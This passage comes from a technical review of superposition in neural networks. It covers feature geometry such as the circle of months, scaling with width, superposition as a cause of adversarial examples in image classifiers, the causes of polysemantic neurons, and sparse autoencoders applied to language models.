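A ReLU model can either filter out interference or exploit it. Prieto and colleagues found that it exploits interference mainly when the hidden layer is very narrow or when training includes weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Filtering requires a direction of length about one for every feature the model represents, so the squared lengths add up to about n for n features. Exploiting interference by keeping m principal components requires a total of only m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, weight decay therefore penalises full filtering about 50 times as heavily as keeping 200 principal components.

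They first tested this on 12 synthetic features arranged in a ring, where neighbours tended to be active together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as the linear model did. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, which 12 features can form only in six or more dimensions. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

The Wikipedia models showed a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay. By contrast, nothing in the standard toy model would place "chemistry" near "biology", because overlap between features that are often active together only causes errors there.

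The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, even in a model with 1,000 dimensions. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and principal component analysis of the raw data gives the same circle. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, although no two of their directions were at right angles. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a passage containing "December" had a higher reading for "Christmas". If a passage listed all twelve months, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled, which prevented a false positive.

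Filtering and constructive interference can work together on a single word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model's output for it was almost useless. In real passages, where related words were present, the model explained more than half of the word's variance. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the output for it.

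The model has barely stored "Beatles" and largely infers it from the words that appear with it. Prieto and colleagues also found this at a larger scale, where words that the models reconstructed poorly still fell into sensible clusters. Finding a feature's direction in a meaningful place is therefore weak evidence that the network can recover that feature.

The older view that interference is harmful still applies to thousands of words. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. Groups of words also lost their ordered arrangement at different widths. As the hidden layer widened, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals were still in order.

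Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far. But a bag of words discards word order and grammar. They also have no complete theory of when constructive interference replaces filtering.

### Deriving the circle from word counts

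Researchers can calculate such arrangements in advance for word embeddings. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example, in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation, which gave very similar results in practice, and solved for the whole course of training in terms of the text's statistics. The embeddings learn one orthogonal subspace after another, much as a deep linear network learns its modes.

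What they learn depends on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. The matrix that matters has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry of M is zero if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that. The principal components of the trained embeddings are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size.

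*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used this result to derive the circle of months. The paper observed that the interval between two months almost entirely determines how often they occur together, relative to chance. For example, January and March are related in roughly the same way as June and August. Each row in the 12 × 12 block of M for the months is then a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, and plotting each month's sine value against its cosine value gives a circle.

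Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. If the association between words decays exponentially with the distance between them, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

1/√(1 + (πσn)²)

where σ measures how slowly the association decays. The slow waves are therefore the largest, which is why a two-dimensional plot shows a clean circle. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same method predicts an open, rippled curve. It also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a few principal components, because a sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line.

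These predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. To test how much the circle depends on the months themselves, the researchers erased every entry of M that linked one month to another, then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a 25,000-word vocabulary from the remaining entries. The months, apart from the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order.

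The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and together such words contain enough information to order the months. The eigenvalues for seasonal variation grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas erasing the links between months alters only 144 entries. A toy model containing only the twelve months would leave out this cause.

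*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. The extended theory predicts that the embeddings of stars and other celestial objects form a sphere, which matches what researchers had recently found in large language models.

None of these derivations needs a ReLU, so linear models explain more about feature geometry than the toy model with independent features suggested. But the proofs cover only embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. A language model can use context to distinguish the month of May from the verb, and its circle of months becomes cleaner in later layers when the prompt makes the meaning clear. Karkada and colleagues do not explain how this happens.

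### Features with more than one dimension

The circles made it less clear what counts as a single feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that a language model can have features that are irreducibly multidimensional. They define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A location might split into independent latitude and longitude. A set of dog breeds, each with its own axis, splits because a dog has only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

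Under the revised superposition hypothesis, activations are still sums of many sparse features, but each feature may occupy a small subspace instead of a line. These subspaces are nearly orthogonal to one another.

To find candidates, the researchers grouped the directions found by sparse autoencoders according to how closely they aligned. This revealed circles for days and months in both GPT-2, an early language model, and Mistral 7B, a larger one. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers then asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, even though it had both circles.

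In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation vector. They also found that the activation shifted slightly towards Sunday in phrases such as "very early on Monday" and towards Tuesday in "very late on Monday", which suggests that the circle is continuous.

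A later paper, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), casts doubt on the continuity. It reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The model does represent the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, which separated late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours.

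For prompts such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, not around the ring, so the gaps between days did not represent uncertainty either. Small changes to an activation also had less effect near the seven days than between them, which is consistent with the days being separate states. This last result is weaker evidence, because part of the pattern came from the model's outputs for the weekday names, and nobody fully understands why such insensitive regions exist. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding discreteness, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested a concept with continuous values, such as colour.

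It is also less clear that models use the circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and others in which Llama represented cyclic concepts in a circle but used base-10 addition to reason about them. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because replacing Monday's position with Thursday's changes the day that later layers use, which changes the answer however they compute the sum.

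Seven separate states in calendar order could be seven one-dimensional features whose overlaps reflect how often the days occur together. Prieto and colleagues point out that their circle of months formed this way, from the compression of one-dimensional features. On this reading, the circles do not refute the hypothesis that every feature is a single direction.

### Does the arrangement carry its own meaning?

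Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, raises a separate objection that superposition alone cannot explain why features lie where they do. In a thought experiment, a researcher has a perfect list of a layer's features and knows when each is active. If superposition fully explained the layer's geometry, the researcher could give a colleague this list and say that any set of nearly orthogonal directions would do. The colleague could then build a replacement layer, but the features for the days of the week would be in no particular order, and related features would no longer lie near each other. Later layers may rely on this arrangement, so the replacement would be less useful. Giving the colleague the actual directions would fix the replacement, but it would not explain why the features are arranged that way.

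How far this argument applies depends on how common such structure is. One of Engels's co-authors replied to the post that, of about 2,000 clusters they examined in Mistral 7B, only the days and months were clearly interesting. Mendel also relies on broader evidence, including two-dimensional maps of feature directions in which related features lie close together throughout. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that certain findings about orthogonality and geometric shapes are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. That criticism hardly applies to the calendar circles, because twelve months placed at random around a circle would be in calendar order, in either direction, only about once in 20 million attempts.

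The best reply is that the arrangement reflects correlations between the features. A commenter on the post noted that the correlations between all pairs determine the whole geometry except for an overall rotation. Mendel's post had allowed that the researcher might pass on these correlations along with the list of features. Another commenter objected that this concedes the point, because a full table of correlations contains nearly everything of interest in the directions.

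Both comments conflate two kinds of correlation. The angles between feature directions, together with the directions' lengths, determine the geometry up to a rotation or reflection. But how often features are active together is a property of the data, and it determines the angles only if training links the two. In 2024 the reply did not explain that link. Karkada and colleagues have since derived one for word embeddings, and Prieto and colleagues have demonstrated one in autoencoders. Mendel was right about superposition with interchangeable features, but a theory that includes the data's correlations can predict much of the structure that seemed to lie outside it. Elhage and colleagues' experiments with correlated pairs had already suggested this.

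But correlations cannot explain every arrangement of features. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, and a second to add numbers modulo 113. No pair of cities or numbers appeared more than once, so the inputs had no correlations for the networks to copy. The first network still learned a map and the second learned circles, because coordinates, sines and cosines are useful for those tasks. When the researchers kept only the directions encoding these quantities, accuracy stayed above 93% in both networks. When they removed those directions, accuracy fell to 22% for the cities and 3% for the sums.

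## Do large networks behave as the toy models predict?

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from their toy models to large networks, along with the mixture of polysemantic neurons and monosemantic ones, which respond to a single feature. They thought a link between superposition and adversarial examples might carry over too. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training, and their doubts about the shapes proved justified in later toy models with thousands of features. Researchers have since tested the predictions they trusted more on trained networks, along with a newer prediction about how loss falls as width increases.

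Researchers don't have a list of a large network's features, but they can start with the output layer, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. If they treat the answers as features, they can read the features' directions from those weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) from 4,096 dimensions. Some of the directions in each model must overlap, but further evidence is needed to show that the overlap has the effects seen in toy models.

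### Loss and width

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute part of this to overlapping features. They trained ReLU output models on features of unequal frequency. In their main experiments, the probability of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α meant more uneven frequencies.

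Weight decay controlled how much superposition the model had. Ordinary weight decay made the model drop rare features, which left little superposition. A reversed version pulled every feature vector towards length one, so the model represented all the features.

Suppose first that the model stores the m most common features perfectly and drops the rest. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2, so their average square is 4/3, and the loss is 4/3 times the sum of the dropped features' probabilities. When α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, this sum falls as 1/m^(α − 1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

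If the model stores every feature, the loss comes from interference. When feature j alone is active, it adds xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) to the reading of feature i, which contributes a squared error proportional to (wᵢ·wⱼ)². The Welch bound also has a version for the average of this quantity over all pairs. The squared dot products of all the directions, including each with itself, add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of WᵀW. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to n if every direction has length one, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. Removing the n dot products of directions with themselves and dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives

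average squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

When there are many more features than dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 features, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Random directions also average 1/m, so the features need no special arrangement to get close to this minimum. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the loss.

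Liu and colleagues argue that the bias and ReLU do not change this exponent. In their experiments, the exponent stayed close to 1 unless the frequencies were very uneven. When α was above 1.5, the exponent was about 2(α − 1), a rule they observed but did not fully derive. Guo and colleagues found that without the pull towards length one, the 1/m rule holds only in models wide enough to represent every feature.

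To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues used four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features. The average squared overlap between the rows of the output layer fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss with

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on model size, and varies with the test data and the model family. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models trained by DeepMind to study scaling, they converted a published exponent for the number of parameters into one for width and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

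These exponents are close to 1, though the first is about two error bars below it. They are also evidence against the version of the toy model without superposition. Token frequencies have an α of about 1, and at that value this version predicts almost no improvement with width. It would need an α of about 1.9 to produce an exponent of 0.91.

The evidence that overlap causes the loss is weaker. The 1/m fall in overlap is close to what random directions would give, so it mainly shows that the rows are well spread out. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In one, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, which average out as the network widens. Liu and colleagues reply that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs, and that language models have less than they need.

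Larger models in these families also have more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to limited width and limited depth are roughly balanced, so their total still falls as about 1/m. If so, superposition explains only part of the measured curve. Widening a model while keeping its depth fixed would be a cleaner test.

Language models also differ from the toy model on weight decay. Ordinary weight decay suppresses superposition in the toy model, but language models show strong superposition without reversed weight decay. Liu and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that the cross-entropy loss may favor superposition, or that language models are wide enough to give every token a nearly orthogonal direction.

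A scaling law describes how the loss changes when engineers enlarge a model but keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. A better architecture, dataset or optimiser can lower the loss at the same width. Even in the toy model, a different weight decay changes both the loss and the exponent. The 1/m rule therefore predicts how much widening a model lowers the loss under one recipe, but it does not limit how quickly models can improve when the recipe changes.

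### Why overlap helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. In the ReLU output model, the attacker adds a small vector to the feature values. This changes the model's output for feature i, before the bias and ReLU, by the dot product of that vector with row i of WᵀW. Without superposition, the row has only one nonzero entry, so the attacker has to change feature i itself. With superposition, the row also contains feature i's overlaps with other features, so the attacker can affect the output by changing all of those features a little at once.

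An attack of length ε can cause a change of at most ε times the length of the row. If wᵢ has length one, this maximum is ε/√Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality, and the squared error is ε²/Dᵢ. Compared with a feature that has its own dimension, the squared error is therefore twice as large for a feature in an opposite pair and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues attacked a model with changes to its inputs, each up to a tenth as long as the average input. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, 1/Dᵢ. Training models on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the inputs.

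Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition could explain several other facts about adversarial examples. If robust networks have to give up superposition, they should represent fewer features and perform worse on ordinary inputs, but be easier to interpret. If correlations in the data determine how features overlap, an attack designed for one network should often work on another trained on similar data. The researchers were still hesitant to apply the idea to real networks, because adversarial examples already had good explanations that did not involve superposition.

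### Attacks on image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. They first repeated the toy experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training again reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

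They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. Because the true features were unknown, they fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and used the reconstruction error as a substitute measure of superposition. With the same number of active latents (the directions an autoencoder learns), the more robust networks had lower error. Attacks also activated more latents. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 on average, compared with 128 for images altered by a weak one-step attack and 351 for images altered by a strong multi-step attack.

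Superposition predicts both results, but other explanations are possible. A robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions, even if its features overlap just as much. An attacked image is also unusual, and unusual inputs could activate extra latents for reasons unrelated to interference. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

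Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such a test by controlling the number of dimensions. They began with small linear networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. If w_s and w_t are the output directions of the true class and the class that the attacker wants, and Wₑ maps the input to the hidden layer, then the best small attack points along

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

With three classes for every hidden dimension, attacks found by following the gradient had cosine similarities of 0.92–0.97 with this prediction. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

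The small networks also supported the explanation of why attacks transfer. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data fixed the order of the classes around a circle, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images and inserted a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed a model's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions, then correlated the predictions with the measured effects, excluding the true and target classes.

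| Dataset | Correlation with one dimension per five classes | Correlation with one dimension per class | Accuracy on unaltered images (narrow layer → wide layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 58.7% → 89.3% |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 67.1% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 66.3% → 70.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 55.5% → 58.8% |

The prediction works well when dimensions are scarce and poorly otherwise. Some of the correlation follows from the design. Every class score is a weighted sum of the same few activations, so an attack that changes those activations will usually affect several scores. The correlation also describes the form of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the narrow layer greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images, although the overlap between classes grew in the same way in a different type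 of classifier that lost less accuracy.

The effect does not require an artificial narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues removed that layer and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay thus increased interference here but reduced superposition in the scaling experiments, probably because the toy model could drop rare features, while the classifier still had to distinguish all ten classes and represented them in fewer dimensions.

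These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. An attack exploits whatever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. In a classifier with more dimensions than it needs, that weakness may have little to do with overlap between classes.

### A result that went the other way

If superposition is what makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure that does not require known features. They fit a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

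F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. When the researchers compressed transformers that sort or reverse short sequences, the networks eventually failed, but the measured number of effective features did not rise above the number of dimensions. One would expect this if the networks' features were not sparse enough for superposition.

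Adversarial training had mixed effects on the number of effective features. In some cases, networks trained to distinguish two classes of image roughly doubled their effective features, while some layers of ten-class networks lost up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the later layers increased up to fourfold.

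Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become more robust by adding features, while one without it has to lose some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and so may have had little spare capacity. However, the two groups also measured superposition differently. Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features depends on how evenly a network uses its latents, not on how much the latents' directions overlap. A robust network might therefore have more features while avoiding the overlaps that are easiest to attack. Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than their total superposition would predict, which suggests something similar.

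Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. For the layer with the most effective features, the paper gives two estimates of their number, 5,600 and 10,000, both at least ten times the layer's width of roughly 500. This is evidence of strong superposition if the autoencoder's latents correspond to real features, but the researchers recommend using the measure for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

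### Mixed neurons in language models

Researchers built the toy models to explain polysemantic neurons. In 2023 Gurnee and others looked for neurons in large language models that respond to particular properties of text. According to the review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they found that early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features. The absolute-value model of Elhage and colleagues had a similar mixture, and its neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

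Many neurons in that model had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature. This matches a pattern researchers had already noticed in language models, where many neurons seem to have a clear meaning when one looks only at the texts that activate them most, but also respond more weakly to unrelated texts.

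Some counts of polysemantic neurons use a loose definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in several datasets. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, these sets overlapped by more than 60%, about twice what chance would produce. But a neuron that responds to any discussion of films would count as polysemantic by this measure.

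Words with several meanings can also make a neuron seem to combine unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to "tie" in texts about clothing and texts about football may only be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier research on polysemanticity had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

A neuron that does combine unrelated features may do so for reasons other than superposition. Besides the rotation of orthogonal features, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists training that spreads one feature over several neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages this because a copy of the feature survives when one neuron is off. But when Bereska and colleagues applied dropout to small networks, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest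 that the extra copies used up capacity. If so, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

### Polysemantic by chance

The explanation based on random starting weights comes from Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They changed the ReLU output model by removing the bias, making exactly one feature active on each input, and adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute hidden activations. They also gave the model at least as many neurons as features.

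Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Ignoring interference and constant factors, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²)|Wₖᵢ| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is larger for larger weights, but the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Weights above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and the others shrink. This threshold rises as the feature's direction approaches length one. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.1 when |wᵢ|² is 0.9 and 0.5 when |wᵢ|² is 0.98. Eventually only one weight survives, usually the one that was largest at the start.

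Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them has to leave the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the output ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. With about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

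n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still gives four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments across this range agreed fairly well with the formula. A layer wide enough to avoid accidental polysemanticity would need roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

The two features on a shared neuron point in opposite directions, as two features do when they share one dimension in the original toy model. Overlapping directions alone therefore do not show that a layer has fewer dimensions than features.

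A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier post about this work, objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If features were sometimes active together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The rerun of the original toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions gives the objection some support. Its features could occur together, and the apparent superposition disappeared with longer training. Lecomte and colleagues also relied on a penalty that developers seldom use in large models. They expect activation functions or other common components to have a similar effect, but did not test this.

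The starting point also seemed to matter in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), where models whose biases started at negative values developed more monosemantic neurons. In the same paper, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more frequent, with no sharp transition. Elhage and colleagues instead found that polysemantic neurons appeared as features became rarer, in what looked like an abrupt change. Because both toy models can produce polysemantic neurons, finding such neurons in a language model doesn't show which toy model it resembles.

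### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Polysemantic neurons could result from a shortage of neurons or from chance, and both explanations predict more of them when features are rarer. Making features rarer would therefore not show which explanation is right. Rarer features make superposition more worthwhile when neurons are scarce. They also occur together less often, so even when neurons are plentiful, accidental sharing of a neuron does less harm and is more likely to persist.

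A better experiment would vary the number of features while keeping the width fixed, and continue training until the arrangement stopped changing. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, an activation function that favors features aligned with neurons, and data with only 512 features, there should be no polysemantic neurons if polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, whereas the formula for chance predicts 64. The formula predicts 16 with 256 features and 256 with 1,024, so the number would rise steadily before the layer was full. If it instead stayed near zero until there were more features than neurons, a shortage would be the better explanation. The experiment should also let features occur together and leave out the special penalty, because the chance account's assumptions on these two points are its most doubtful.

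The experiment is harder to run on a language model because nobody knows how many features its training data contain. Widening the model may not help, because a wider model may learn features that a narrower one ignored and end up with just as many features per neuron. Researchers could instead train the same model several times from different random starting weights and track a fixed list of recognisable features. If the same unrelated features shared a neuron far more often than chance allows, the random starting weights could not fully explain the sharing. Different pairings in each run would be less informative, because a shortage of neurons could also produce them if there are many equally good ways to combine the features.

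Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a single trained neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and resuming training. If two features had come to share the neuron by accident, each copy might take over one of them. The same split could occur in a layer with too few neurons, so the experimenter would also need to check the loss. It should fall noticeably if neurons were scarce, but hardly change if the sharing had been harmless.

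## What happened when feature-finding methods left the toy setting?

If a network's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, as in the toy models, researchers should be able to recover those directions from the activations alone. Arora and colleagues had already split word vectors this way. Sparse autoencoders do the same for a network's activations, and researchers have used them in settings ranging from synthetic data to commercial language models.

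### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the activation vector h that it receives. Its hidden neurons are called latents. The value of latent i is

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

and the autoencoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ has length one and serves as an estimate of a feature's direction. Training adjusts all the u, b, d and c to minimise the average of

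|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, rewards using few latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. With no penalty, a wide autoencoder could copy its input perfectly without finding any features. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU is a weaker way to read features than the sparse optimisation used in compressed sensing, but it is closer to what the network's own layers can do.

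The penalty also makes the estimates too small. If a single latent z represents a feature with value x, its part of the loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = x − λ/2. Some later designs avoid this, such as TopK autoencoders, which drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.

### From synthetic data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, first tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and added a few together to make each activation. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. To score an autoencoder, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities between these pairs.

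The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find other directions that reconstructed the activations just as well. The method worked over nearly a tenfold range of λ and with up to eight times as many latents as features. When λ was too small, the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately but did not recover the features, so accurate reconstruction was poor evidence of success even in the toy setting.

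Sharkey and colleagues then looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features. One sign was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes. They reasoned that wrong directions could vary in many ways, while there was only one correct set to agree on. When they applied the method to a small six-layer language model, the results looked so different from the toy results that they could not tell whether it had worked.

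In 2023 two groups reported success on real language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They concentrated on latents whose meaning was easy to check, such as one for Arabic script, and measured how much more likely that script was when the latent was active. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model describe each latent and scored the description by how well it predicted when the latent was active. They concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models.

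*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

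The researchers used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each latent's description matched the text that activated it. They also changed the values of latents to see how the output changed. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error, and raising it made the model report an error in code that had none. Randomly chosen latents were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Of the latents they checked, 82% had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers.

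These are good reasons to think that many latents represent concepts in the model. But the ratings measure only whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for scientists that splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The wider autoencoder may be showing finer detail that the network really represents.

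The loss can favor splitting even when there is no finer detail to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others on 100-dimensional data. The data came from two round clusters, so it had two true features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A lower loss from a wider dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network has more features.

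Absorption produces the gaps that the ratings of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents could not detect. Chanin and others found a latent in the language model Gemma 2 2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to the word "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. Switching off that latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter relative to the wrong letters by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5.

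The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the features "begins with S" and "is the word 'short'" have orthogonal directions w₁ and w₂, each of length one. Most S words then have the activation vector w₁, while "short" has w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder with one latent per feature uses two latents on "short", each with the value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent instead points along w₁ + w₂ and the first is inactive on "short", the reconstruction is still perfect, but the only active latent has the value √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

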